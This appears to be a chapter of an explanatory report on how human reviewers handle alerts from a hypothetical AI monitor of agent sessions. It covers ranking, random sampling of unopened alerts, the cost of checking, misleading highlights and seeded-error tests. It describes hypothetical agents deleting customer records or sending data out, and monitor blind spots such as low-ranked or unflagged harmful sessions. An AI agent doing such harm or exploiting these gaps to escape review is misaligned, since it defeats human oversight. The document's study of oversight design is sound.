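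The 2023 figures allow a rough estimate of when a stronger cue is worth using. With one cue in six wrong, students would be right in about 76% of searches with the arrow and 74% with the icon, and the arrow is much faster. If accuracy in each condition stayed the same, the icon would become more accurate once more than about 23% of cues were wrong. The choice also depends on how serious each kind of error is. Even with one cue in six wrong, the icon would be the better choice, leaving speed aside, if an error caused by a wrong cue were more than about one and a half times as serious as an error made with a correct cue.

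People would probably trust the arrow less if it were wrong more often, so these break-even points are only illustrative. They don't apply to the invented AI monitor, whose alerts are wrong 92% of the time. Its reviewers might learn to ignore a red mark, so the mark would neither attract their attention nor persuade them.

In most alert displays, the aim is to mark a case so that reviewers reach it in time, without suggesting what they should conclude about it. Movement is useful for the few cases that can't wait, if it stays close to the case and stops when the reviewer acknowledges the alert. The cockpit rule already requires that crews be able to acknowledge and silence each warning or caution, unless the signal has to be continuous. Red can be reserved more easily for urgent cases if nothing else on the screen uses it. A label such as "check where this data was sent" directs the reviewer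 to what she needs to examine without giving her a conclusion to accept or reject, as "data theft" would.

Highlighting within a case needs more caution, because it affects which evidence the reviewer reads. If the monitor searches for only one kind of harm, the display can include a note about this beside the highlighted passage, so that reviewers don't assume the rest of the record is safe. This note may not be enough. Huegli and colleagues' screeners knew that a frame might be wrong and that a gun or knife might be elsewhere in the bag, but those who had miscues still found fewer knives. The researchers recommend that every bag with a frame get a second search, whatever the first screener thinks of the frame, and that screeners continue to inspect the whole image for guns, knives and bombs.

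## Ordering the queue and deciding what goes unreviewed

The hypothetical AI monitor raises 218 alerts a day, 18 of them on harmful sessions. At five minutes each, checking all 218 would take about 18 hours. If the company has time for only 60 reviews a day, 158 alerts will stay unopened, and the order of the queue determines which ones.

### Ranking, grouping, suppression and hiding

Ranking orders alerts by importance and keeps them all on the list. Grouping combines alerts that seem to have the same cause into one entry. Suppression takes less important alerts off the main screen but lets the reviewer call them up, whereas hiding removes them altogether. The definitions of suppression and hiding come from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), which calls hiding "filtering."

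| Method | What the reviewer sees | Error that goes out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Every alert, in order | A serious case ranked below the point where the reviewer stops |
| Grouping | One entry per group | A separate problem that the system has put in the wrong group |
| Suppression | The main alerts, and the rest on request | A serious case that nobody thinks to call up |
| Hiding | Only the main alerts | Any serious case among the alerts removed |

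Grouping alarms by cause is a less obvious way to leave some of them unreviewed. When a pump stops in a power station, the flow of water falls, so the system may show only the pump alarm and list the low-flow alarm under it. If a pipe is also leaking, the operator may miss the leak because the low-flow alarm is hidden in the pump's entry.

Reviewers cannot correct the automation's mistakes in cases that are hidden from them. One of Zhou's X-ray modes hid "Safe" bags, including some that contained forbidden items. An alert threshold also hides cases, including the two harmful sessions a day that the monitor does not flag.

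All four methods still show reviewers the false alerts near the top of the queue. Reviewers therefore see far more of the system's false alerts than of its misses and low-ranked mistakes, and may conclude that its only fault is being too cautious.

### Sixty reviews for 218 alerts

If the reviewer opens 60 alerts in random order, she will reach about 5 of the 20 harmful sessions on average. Opening them in order of arrival gives the same result if harm is equally common at all times of day. If she instead opens all 32 high alerts and a random 28 of the 186 low ones, she will reach about 12.9 harmful sessions on average, 12 through the high alerts and 0.9 through the low ones.

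The ranking more than doubles the number of harmful sessions she reaches in the same five hours. It leaves about 5 a day in low-ranked alerts that nobody opens, and the monitor never flags another 2.

On any one day, the sample of low alerts may give no hint of this. The chance that it contains none of the six harmful sessions is

(158/186) × (157/185) × (156/184) × (155/183) × (154/182) × (153/181) = 0.37

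Each fraction is the chance that one more of the six falls among the 158 low alerts she leaves unopened. So on about 37% of days, the 28 low alerts she opens contain no sign that the ranking makes mistakes.

She can address this by continuing to draw the sample and pooling the results over several days. The chance of finding nothing falls to 5% over three days and 0.1% over a week. On average, a week's sample contains 6.3 harmful sessions. Since she opens 28 of every 186 low alerts, each harmful session she finds represents about 6.6 among all the low alerts, which gives an estimate of 42 a week. This matches the true total, but the estimate for any single week could easily be a third too high or too low.

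A smaller sample leaves more time for other alerts but takes longer to give an answer:

| Low alerts drawn at random each day | Days on which the sample contains no harmful session | Average time to find 25 harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 37% | 4 weeks |
| 8 | 77% | 14 weeks |
| 0 | 100% | Never |

If the monitor's score is still informative within the low level, drawing 28 low alerts at random will find fewer harmful sessions than opening the 28 with the highest scores. The company could open 20 by score and 8 at random, and base its estimate on the random 8 only. Reviewers shouldn't choose the random sample themselves, because they would tend to pick cases that look suspicious.

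The random sample is most useful when something changes. Suppose the agents begin to do a new kind of harm that the monitor scores too low, and the number of harmful sessions in the low level doubles from 6 to 12 a day. The high alerts would not show the change, since 37.5% of them would still be correct. With 28 random reviews a day, the number of harmful sessions in the sample would rise from about 6 a week to about 13, a larger increase than chance would normally produce.

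Sampling works much less well for sessions the monitor did not flag. If the reviewer sampled 28 of these a day, they would find one harmful session about every 175 days, so planting known cases tests for misses faster.

### Alerts that security teams never open

Many security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intrusions, receive more alerts than they can investigate. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*. First-tier analysts decide whether each alert is justified, correct its priority if necessary, and pass difficult alerts to a second tier for in-depth investigation.

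Fuchs (2026) reports that an enterprise receives more than 3,000 alerts a day, in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Fuchs also says that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations, though this is not an industry average. Two thirds of the teams in the institute's 2025 survey could not keep pace with their alerts.

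Staff numbers make the figure plausible. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common size for a fully staffed centre was 2 to 10 people, and that 79% of centres operate around the clock. If ten analysts each work five eight-hour shifts a week, spend 80% of that time on alerts and need two minutes for each, they can open 9,600 alerts a week. At 3,000 alerts a day, 21,000 arrive each week, so more than half go unopened.

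Teams therefore depend on software to rank alerts, and AI tools are now common in this work. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. A team without a defined workflow may have no fixed rule for which alerts to leave unopened.

Rieger and colleagues tested whether large language models could rank alerts. They gave eight models 178 alerts that people had labelled. The models had to say whether each alert was true or false and rate its priority as low, medium, high or critical. Several models recognised most of the true alerts, but all eight had trouble rating priority. Some identified most of the high-severity alerts but also gave many less severe alerts the same rating.

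Marking too many alerts "high" leaves no time to review the rest. If the invented monitor marked 60 alerts "high" instead of 32, and the same 12 were harmful, the reviewer would spend her whole day on them. She would reach only slightly fewer harmful sessions, 12 instead of 12.9, but she would open no low alerts, so she could not discover any harmful sessions ranked low.

### Lists, panels and alarm reduction in control rooms

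In the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms came on, and the operators struggled to pick out the important ones. Engineers responded with systems that remove or rank alarms automatically. In a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission study, six two-person crews of professional operators used several of these designs in a full simulator in Norway.

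Each crew completed 16 trials, two with each of eight alarm systems. One of the two was a simpler disturbance and the other a more complex one. The systems differed in three respects:

- **Format.** Some used tiles, which are labelled panels that always stay in the same place. Others combined a few tiles with a scrolling list of messages, or built the alarms into diagrams of the plant.
- **Reduction.** The software removed no alarms, about 50% of them (those with no operational importance) or about 75% (also those that repeated what another alarm showed).
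- **Availability.** The crew could either call up the removed alarms on request, which is suppression, or see them on a separate low-priority screen.

Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The alarm systems had few significant effects on performance, even though the researchers used a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.1). They attribute this to good designs and to the other displays in the simulator, which let operators change how they gathered information when the alarms became hard to use. With only six crews, the study could also have missed moderate differences.

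The operators' preferences were much clearer. All 12 ranked the system without alarm reduction last, and 10 ranked the largest reduction first. Ten also preferred suppression to the separate low-priority screen, where they found little of use and worried about reading the wrong list. But they did not want alarms to disappear completely. After a reactor shuts down, for example, operators use the expected alarms to confirm that everything is happening as it should.

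These preferences are weak evidence about automation errors, because the experiment did not vary whether the software removed the right alarms. Operators reported no loss of important information, so suppression did them no harm. One said he favoured the maximum reduction only on the assumption that the logic was completely correct. A company that cannot assume this about its own monitor has less reason to follow the operators' choice.

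The operators also said that when many alarms came in, the message list was slow to read and they turned to the tiles or plant diagrams. They disliked having alarms on pages they couldn't see, yet most stopped scrolling as their workload rose. At the busiest moments, putting an alarm on the second page therefore had much the same effect as suppressing it.

Most earlier experiments that compared lists with panels found that panels worked better when there were many alarms. Kragt had 24 trainees from chemical plants use both, and they performed worse with a sequential text list, especially when many alarms came in quick succession. Operators can recognise a familiar group of lit tiles by its position, but patterns among alarms are hard to recognise in a list. Fink and colleagues tested 15 licensed nuclear operators and found that they could access information faster with tiles than with a screen.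 But a panel needs a fixed place for every possible alarm, so it suits a plant with known equipment better than a queue of AI sessions that are all different.

Studies of alarm reduction and prioritisation have mixed results. Fink and colleagues suppressed the alarms that normally follow a plant shutdown, and operators missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with a typical tile display. Baker and colleagues removed about half of all alarms, but crews detected only 51% of events that came late in a disturbance, compared with 81% of early ones. In a study by Fujita, crews with colour-coded priorities were no faster to identify the first fault but detected a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios.

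Part of the explanation may be that reducing alarms changes both the share of alerts that matter and the time available for each. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues tested these separately in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, where 45 people classified messages in a scrolling list while doing a second task. Targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, and a new message arrived every one, four or eight seconds. The share of targets made no significant difference to detection. People did worse at one message a second than at the two slower rates, which did not differ from each other.

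The experiment had five people in each of its nine groups, so it could have missed a modest effect of the share of targets. If the result holds, removing false alerts helps mainly by giving reviewers more time for the remaining alerts, and it helps little once they have enough time. Reviewers of AI sessions can usually set their own pace within a daily quota, so for them a quota that is too high is the equivalent of a fast list.

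### When a low rank means a longer wait

In a hospital where radiologists eventually read every scan, a low rank delays a case rather than leaving it unopened. If every scan takes equally long to read, software that moves suspected emergencies to the front of a radiology worklist shortens some waits by lengthening others, and doesn't shorten the average wait.

Suppose 20 brain scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. If they are read in order of arrival, the average wait is 57 minutes. If the software moves five scans to the front, those five wait an average of 12 minutes and the other 15 wait an average of 72. A patient whose bleed the software misses is among the 15 and waits, on average, 15 minutes longer than with no ranking.

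The delay grows if new scans keep arriving, because every newly flagged scan goes ahead of the unflagged ones. On a busy night, an unflagged scan could stay near the bottom for hours. The hospital can prevent this with a maximum wait, for instance by moving any scan to the front after 90 minutes. The problem doesn't show up in the average wait for all patients, so the hospital would have to measure the wait separately for serious cases that the software ranked low.

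### Position in the list and the care a case receives

A reviewer who reaches a case may still examine it poorly. The most direct experiments on list position come from software development, where programmers check each other's changes one file at a time. In *First Come First Served* (2022), participants reviewed a change with two planted errors, one in the first file and the other in the last. The researchers randomly assigned which error came first. One error involved an unusual input, and 34 participants found it when its file came first, compared with 18 when it came last.

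The effect of position can also help reviewers. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a study in which 29 expert reviewers saw files listed with those most likely to need attention first, instead of alphabetically. They wrote 23% more comments and were somewhat better at identifying the problematic files.

Comments are an imperfect measure of error detection. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that files higher in the list received more comments but were also disproportionately linked to bugs found later. Reviewers often comment on style or ask for clarification, and they can discuss a file at length without finding the fault in it. The study was observational, so the files near the top may simply have been harder. In the same analysis, each additional file in a change reduced the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held, ten more files would cut the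 odds by about 60%.

If the invented company's reviewer always reads the 32 high alerts first and the 28 randomly sampled low ones at the end of the day, she may examine the low ones less carefully. She would then find fewer of the harmful sessions among them, and the company would conclude that its ranking was better than it is. Mixing the sampled alerts in among the high ones would avoid this. Leaving off their priority labels would also help, so that she doesn't anchor on "low".

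### Rankings that learn from reviewers

Some systems use reviewers' decisions to improve the ranking. In learning to defer, the AI handles the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a person. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that adjusts which cases it passes on as analysts respond.

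The process has three steps. First, a set of classifiers assigns each alert one of five priorities: critical, high, medium, low or normal. The system then looks for an identical alert that an analyst has already judged, and if it finds one, it uses the analyst's priority. For each remaining alert, a second program either accepts the AI's priority or defers the alert to an analyst. This program learns from points:

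| Decision and outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Defers, and the analyst changes the priority to critical | 9 |
| Defers, and the analyst changes it to high, medium, low or normal | 7, 5, 3 or 1 |
| Defers, and the analyst agrees with the AI | −5 |
| Accepts the AI's priority | 0 |

If p is the chance that the AI's priority is wrong, deferring an alert that is actually critical scores 9p − 5(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 36%. For an alert that is actually normal, the average is positive only when p is above 83%. The program therefore learns to use the analyst's time mainly on alerts where a correction would reveal something serious.

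Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of work with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews. On one of their two datasets, the classifiers alone correctly prioritised 62% of critical alerts. The new system correctly prioritised every critical alert it processed, which they report as a 60% improvement.

But the analyst's time ran out when the system had processed only 348 of the 553 critical alerts. The other 205 kept the priorities the classifiers had given them. The researchers assume that 62% of those priorities were right, which is the classifiers' average for all critical alerts. On that assumption, 86% of all the critical alerts ended up with the right priority.

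That is probably too optimistic. The system sorted alerts by the classifiers' priority before deciding what to defer, so a critical alert wrongly marked "low" went towards the back of the queue and was more likely to remain unprocessed. If all 205 had the wrong priority, the overall figure would be only 63%, barely better than the classifiers alone. The true figure may well be between the two, but it can't be determined from the results for processed alerts.

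The same gap affects what the system learns. Accepting the AI's priority earns zero points whether that priority was right or wrong, so the system gets no signal when it accepts a mistake. It partly makes up for this by making 75% of its decisions at random at the start and, by the formula in the paper, about 7% after 12 weeks. These random choices serve the same purpose as the reviewer's sample of low alerts, but only for alerts that the system reaches before time runs out.

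The simulated analyst was also always right, because the researchers used the datasets' correct answers as the analyst's feedback. Real analysts sometimes accept a wrong priority, and the program would lose points for deferring an alert that needed correction. The system would also store the wrong priority and apply it to every later identical alert.

If a company retrains its monitor on past reviews and counts unopened alerts as harmless, it can make the monitor more biased. Suppose the invented company's reviewer opened only the high alerts. After 30 days, the company's records would list 180 harmful sessions from the low level as harmless. A monitor retrained on those records would give similar sessions even lower scores. The next reviewer would be less likely to open them, and the monitor might appear more accurate.

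Leaving unopened alerts out of the training data avoids these false labels, but the monitor would still learn only from cases that ranked highly. The random sample adds examples of low alerts. Because the reviewer opens 28 of 186 low alerts, the company can count each sampled case 6.6 times in training and each high alert once, so that high and low alerts appear in their true proportions. This correction works only if every low alert has some chance of review, so the company has to make sure the sample is reviewed even on busy days, when reviewers will be most tempted to skip it.

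## Giving reviewers the evidence, time and training to check

Ranking and sampling determine which cases a reviewer opens, but she can catch an error in a case only if she has evidence that would look different if the alert were wrong. Suppose the invented AI monitor mistakes the deletion of a temporary file for the deletion of customer records and raises a "high" alert. If the reviewer sees only the monitor's summary of the session, the summary will repeat the mistake. It would support the alert whether the alert was right or wrong, so after reading it she should still put the chance of harm at 37.5%, the usual figure for high alerts. A prompt that asks someone to approve an agent's next action has the same weakness if it contains only the agent's description of that action.

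The raw log of deletions is more useful. Suppose that, among sessions with high alerts, it shows a deleted customer file in 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Finding such a deletion then raises the chance of harm from 37.5% to 83%, and finding none lowers it to 12%. The Allegheny County call workers got this kind of evidence from callers. A second AI model that reads the same session record is only partly independent, since it may misread the record in the same way as the first.

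### When a check is worth its cost

A reviewer who would otherwise act on an alert should check it first if

chance that the alert is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong alert > cost of checking

If she would otherwise ignore the alert, the comparison is between the cost of checking and the chance that the alert is right, multiplied by the cost of ignoring a correct alert. A check is worthwhile only if it is cheaper than both alternatives. Schuler derives equivalent conditions from a model by Yang. With K for the cost of checking, A for the cost of acting on a wrong alert and I for the cost of ignoring a correct one, they become

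K/I < PPV < 1 − K/A

Suppose the invented company lets its reviewer suspend an agent without reading the session record. A needless suspension wastes 30 minutes of staff time, and a harmful session that nobody stops costs 10 hours. The average cost of each response, in minutes per alert, is then:

| | Suspend at once | Ignore | Check, if it takes 5 minutes | Check, if it takes 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
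| High alert (37.5% correct) | 19 | 225 | 5 | 25 |
| Low alert (3.2% correct) | 29 | 19 | 5 | 25 |

If a check takes five minutes, the reviewer should check every alert. If the evidence is spread over several systems and takes 25 minutes to assemble, her best policy is to suspend every agent with a high alert and ignore every low alert. She would then check nothing, and the six harmful sessions a day among the low alerts would continue. The alerts are equally accurate in both cases, and only the time needed to gather the evidence differs.

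The table's figures are for a check that always reveals whether an alert is correct. If a check exposes only some of the false alerts, the time saved falls in proportion. A five-minute check that exposed a quarter of the false high alerts, and never led the reviewer to reject a correct one, would save 4.7 minutes compared with suspending every agent, slightly less than the time the check takes.

Reviewers' incentives may also differ from the company's. If a manager demands 20 reviews an hour, checking carefully makes it harder for a reviewer to meet that target, even though each careful check is worth just as much to the company. Time limits can also affect judgement. Pathologists moved further towards the AI's estimates when they had a ten-second countdown.

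### Raw data and the cry-wolf effect

Gérard and Manzey (2010) studied access to raw data in a simulated chemical plant. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) extended this work in four experiments with 256 participants. People ignored far fewer alerts when they could check them, but this improvement had a downside.

Participants did the ordering and container tasks that Wiczorek and Manzey also used. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The experimenters varied how many containers were faulty across five groups, so that the groups' alerts were correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

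In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alert. Of the 35 whose alerts were correct half the time or less, 16 ended up ignoring more than 90% of their alerts. In the second experiment, 80 other students could open a conclusive picture of each container. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on orders. In the groups whose alerts were correct 10% or 30% of the time, nobody ignored more than 90% of alerts, and only two of the 32 people ignored more than half in the second block of trials. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one whose alerts were correct 90% of the time.

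The groups with the least accurate alerts made the most accurate decisions about them. The 10% group judged 98% of its alerts correctly, compared with 87% in the 90% group, because people in the 90% group repaired many containers without checking them first. Ignoring an alert in the 10% group had the same one-in-ten chance of being wrong as obeying one in the 90% group, and both errors lost the same number of points. People usually accepted the risk of an unnecessary repair but not the risk of a missed fault.

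The checks took time from the other task. In the three groups whose alerts were correct half the time or less, people completed an average of 60.5 orders, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. This 19% drop is approximate because the two experiments had different participants, who could earn different bonuses.

Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checks "over-checking", but the scoring suggests that little was wasted. For every 100 containers, the 10% group received about 42 alerts, of which about four were correct. A wrong decision left a participant four points worse off than a right one, so ignoring every alert would have lost about 17 points. Checking led to an average of 14 fewer orders across the three groups, which lost about 21 points. If the 10% group's loss of orders was near that average, checking lost about as many points as it saved. In the 30% and 50% groups, ignoring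 every alert would have lost 56 and 107 points, so checking was clearly worthwhile.

The third experiment made each check take about 14 seconds. People checked slightly less often, but only three of 60 ignored more than 80% of their alerts. The fourth experiment kept the shorter check and added a third task. Three of the 12 people in the 10% group then ignored more than 90% of their alerts, and people in the 70% group mostly acted on alerts without checking. Longer checks and extra work both make checking more burdensome, so the rule alone doesn't explain why the extra task had the larger effect. Perhaps a person with three tasks has too little attention left to consider whether to check.

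Raw data can also help people compensate for misses, though again this can take attention away from other work. In *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) had 65 students watch engine gauges while doing two other tasks. Some worked without an alarm, and the others had one that missed between 6% and 31% of critical events. Every group with an alarm did better on the gauges than the group without one. But people with the least reliable alarm put more attention into monitoring and did worse on one of the other tasks. A company that relies on staff to make up for a poor monitor should therefore expect them to get less other work done.

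### Checking after an alert and after silence

Few experiments record how often people check. In Schuler's synthesis, people checked an average of 59% of alerts (from only three publications) and 35% of silences (from only two). For every 10-point rise in the percentage of alerts that were correct, the percentage of alerts people checked fell by about 5 points. For silences, the corresponding fall was about 9 points. The difference between the two falls was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

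People may seem more sensitive to misses than to false alerts partly because of how researchers express the error rates. Schuler reports that in Gérard and Manzey's experiment, reducing the share of correct silences from 98% to 93% had about the same effect as reducing the share of correct alerts from 90% to 70%. Each change made people about 25% less willing to accept the system's output unchecked. Wrong silences rose from 2% to 7% and wrong alerts from 10% to 30%, so both kinds of error became at least three times as common, although a change of five percentage points sounds much smaller than one of 20.

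How much people react to misses also depends on how busy they are. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the same drop from 98% to 93% raised the share of silences that people checked from none to about 40%. When participants had a third task, the share rose only to about 9%.

Schuler also tested the cost-of-checking rule with 125 students, on a joystick task like the one Du, Huang and Yang used. Checking meant switching to the photographs. Across the five groups, alerts were correct between 18% and 67% of the time. The students did not know these figures in advance but received feedback after every trial.

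A correct decision about a threat was worth up to five points. Schuler estimated that looking at the photographs reduced the tracking score by 3.97 points. Checking would therefore raise the total score only if the alert had more than a 79% chance of being right and also more than a 79% chance of being wrong, which is impossible, so the best policy was never to check. Yet the groups still checked between 40% and 65% of alerts in the last quarter of the experiment, down from between 63% and 85% in the first.

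That estimate of how much checking harms tracking is open to question because it compares trials in which people chose to check with trials in which they did not. The people who checked most may have been worse at tracking anyway. Students' total scores rose as they checked less, but practice at tracking could also explain the improvement.

Access to raw data did not prevent the cry-wolf effect in this experiment. In the group whose alerts were correct only 18% of the time, students ignored 8% of alerts without looking in the first quarter and 36% in the last. The contrast with the chemical-plant results suggests that evidence protects against the effect only while people think it is easy enough to use.

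### When an explanation points to the wrong place

An explanation can make an alert easier to check by showing the reviewer which part of the evidence led to it. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested this with photographs of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars. People had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. They always saw the AI's verdict first, and in half of the trials a red box also marked the supposed fault. The experimenters generated the verdicts and boxes with a script so that they could control each type of error.

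In the second of their two experiments, 30 people looked for small fractures:

| AI's verdict | Position of the box | Errors without the box | Errors with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" (correct) | On the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| "Faulty" (correct) | On an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| "Faulty" (wrong) | On an intact bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| "Okay" (wrong) | No box | 43.1% | 50.9% |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. In the second row, the AI was right that the mould contained a fault, but people often overruled it because the bar in the box looked fine. A wrong explanation can therefore lead reviewers to reject correct alerts as well as accept false ones.

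Eye tracking shows how this happened. When the box was on the wrong bar, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. People varied a great deal in how thoroughly they searched.

Overall, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. Most boxes were in the right place, so the gains from correct boxes outweighed the losses from misplaced ones. Both kinds of box appeared on moulds with a real fault, and an error with either kind let a faulty mould through, so these errors can be weighed equally. If people's behaviour stayed the same, the boxes would stop helping with these moulds once about 55% of the boxes were misplaced.

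In the third row, the boxes helped people dismiss false alerts about a second faster without making more errors. Anyone can see that a chocolate bar is intact, but a reviewer of AI sessions may look at a highlighted command and still not know whether it was harmful, so a highlight may save her less time. She also needs the steps before and after the command, and an easy way to search the rest of the record. Highlights can't help her find problems the monitor missed, because the monitor doesn't mark them.

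### Training with real errors

People can learn an alarm's error rates quickly if they find out when they are wrong. Before the chemical-plant experiments, participants practised on 100 containers, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong decision. Afterwards, their estimates of the alarm's hits, misses and false alerts were usually close to the true numbers. On the job, reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, and they may never learn about an error they failed to notice.

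Experience without feedback is a poor substitute for training. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people monitored cockpit displays in three sessions of about 100 minutes each. People caught fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable, and their monitoring did not improve with more time on the system.

Trainers can instead let people experience real automation errors before they start work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Trainees who had seen the aid fail later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Onnasch and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a single failure can change people's trust and behaviour.

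Trust rises more slowly than it falls. Schuler describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified vessels with an aid whose accuracy changed between 55% and 95%. People's use of the aid increased only slowly when its accuracy rose, but changed by a larger amount when its accuracy fell. If an organisation introduces a poor monitor and improves it later, its reviewers may therefore keep treating it as poor.

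Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, describe two such patterns of trust in security work. Participants, who were familiar with technical systems but were not all professional analysts, triaged simulated alerts with an AI system that recommended priorities and gave brief explanations. People who saw misleading recommendations early tended to remain sceptical, and they kept verifying and overriding the system after it improved. Others grew more accepting, deciding faster and disagreeing less often as the session went on. People were also more likely to accept recommendations worded assertively than those worded cautiously.

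The paper reports these patterns without effect sizes or the number of participants, so readers can't tell how strong or common they were. Malamas and Koutras also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which makes it unclear how only some people could have encountered errors early. If the sceptics were those who noticed the first errors, they may have been more careful from the start. An experiment that randomly assigned early or late errors would settle this.

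In the meantime, it makes sense to spread errors throughout training instead of putting them all at the beginning or end. Trainees need to see misses and wrong-priority errors as well as false alerts, along with the raw evidence that reveals each one. They should also know the error rate to expect at work. If half of the practice alerts have the wrong priority but only one in twenty does on the job, trainees may learn to challenge priority labels too readily.

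### Judging before seeing the alert

A reviewer can also form her own judgement before she sees the system's. In the Spanish experiment on defendants, wrong AI assessments misled participants less when they had already given an opinion. This protection may be weaker in an alert queue, because a case's presence there already suggests that something is wrong. The display can hide the alert's level, explanation and highlights until the reviewer records an answer. To hide whether a session was flagged, the company would have to mix unflagged sessions into the queue.

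Judging first takes longer because the reviewer has to search without the system's help. As a rough guide, people in the chocolate experiment took about 55% longer without the red boxes. If the same ratio applied to the invented monitor, a five-minute review would take nearly eight minutes, and the reviewer could open about 37 alerts in five hours instead of 60. The company could still use the levels to select the cases, then shuffle them so that their order did not reveal the levels.

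| | Seeing the alert's details first | Judging first |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| High alerts opened per day | 32 | 32 |
| Low alerts opened per day | 28 | 5 |
| Harmful sessions opened per day, on average | 12.9 | 12.2 |

The loss of harmful sessions is small because the reviewer still opens every high alert. If she correctly upheld 85% of the genuine alerts when she saw the details first, judging first would need to raise that figure to about 90% to catch the same number of harmful sessions. The sample of low alerts shrinks much more, from 28 a day to five. At that rate, finding 25 harmful sessions among them would take about 22 weeks instead of four, so the company would be slow to discover that its ranking had become worse.

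Judging a case before seeing the alert's details also doesn't help a reviewer who lacks independent evidence, because her first judgement would only be a guess. Where the evidence is good, the company could ask for a first judgement on a random quarter of cases. This would add about 45 minutes to the day's 60 reviews and let the company compare the two methods on its own alerts. Recording the reviewer's answers before and after she sees the details would also show how often the details led her to change a right answer to a wrong one.

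## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

People in the Spanish experiment on defendants resisted wrong AI assessments better when they gave their own opinion first, but answering first did not help physicians. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. On the last ten, participants who had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

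A remedy from someone else's experiment may not work for a company's own reviewers. The company can test it by placing known errors, called seeded errors, in the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

### Building the test

1. List the false alerts, misses and wrong-priority errors the system can make, and the correct response to each.
2. Collect cases of each type with a known right answer, such as past sessions that a full investigation has settled. The evidence the reviewer can open must be enough to reveal the error.
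3. Collect similar cases on which the system is right.
4. Show every case in each version of the display, but to different reviewers, so that neither version gets the easier cases. Show some reviewers the same cases with no output from the system, to measure how well people do unaided.
5. Mix the cases into ordinary work in random order, and make sure that nobody acts on a seeded case as if it were real.
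6. Count challenges to correct outputs as well as to wrong ones.

Random order matters because early errors may affect how people treat later outputs. *Bias in the Loop* tested this in an experiment where 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company emissions reports. The AI's suggestions in the first three tables were deliberately either all correct or all wrong.

To test whether reviewers catch harmful sessions that the automation missed, the hypothetical company has to use unflagged sessions. Random sampling alone would take months to find one harmful session among them. If the company adds one known harmful session to each day's sample, it will have 20 results in 20 days.

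### Unwilling to object or unable to tell

Suppose the company compares a plain label with a red, flashing one that reads "urgent". Reviewers see equal numbers of correct and wrong alerts with each label, and the results are:

| Label | Wrong alerts challenged (H) | Correct alerts challenged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Urgent | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

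The urgent label lowered the catch rate by 20 percentage points, mostly because it made reviewers less willing to object. They also challenged half as many correct alerts. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well reviewers tell errors from correct alerts, fell only slightly, while the criterion (c), which measures their reluctance to object, more than doubled. If d′ had stayed at 1.81 and only c had changed, the catch rate would still have fallen to 53%, which accounts for about 17 of the 20 points lost.

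The same catch rate could have a different cause. If reviewers had challenged 50% of the wrong urgent alerts and 20% of the correct ones, d′ would be 0.84 and c would be 0.42. They would be about as willing to object as they were with the plain label, but much less able to tell which alerts were wrong, perhaps because the flashing distracted them from the evidence. The company would then need to remove the distraction, or give reviewers better evidence or more time. Given the original result, it would make more sense to tell reviewers how often urgent alerts are wrong, or to drop any rule that makes an urgent alert harder to reject than a plain one.

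Whether a higher criterion is a fault depends on how much time each kind of mistake loses. At these rates, reviewers of the monitor's 218 daily alerts would wrongly reject 1.8 of the 18 correct alerts and uphold 60 of the 200 false ones with the plain label. With the urgent label, they would reject 0.9 and uphold 100. If, as assumed earlier, a harmful session that nobody stops loses 10 hours and a needless suspension loses 30 minutes, the mistakes would lose 48 hours a day with the plain label and 59 with the urgent one. The urgent label would lose less time than the plain one if an unstopped harmful session lost more than about 22 hours.

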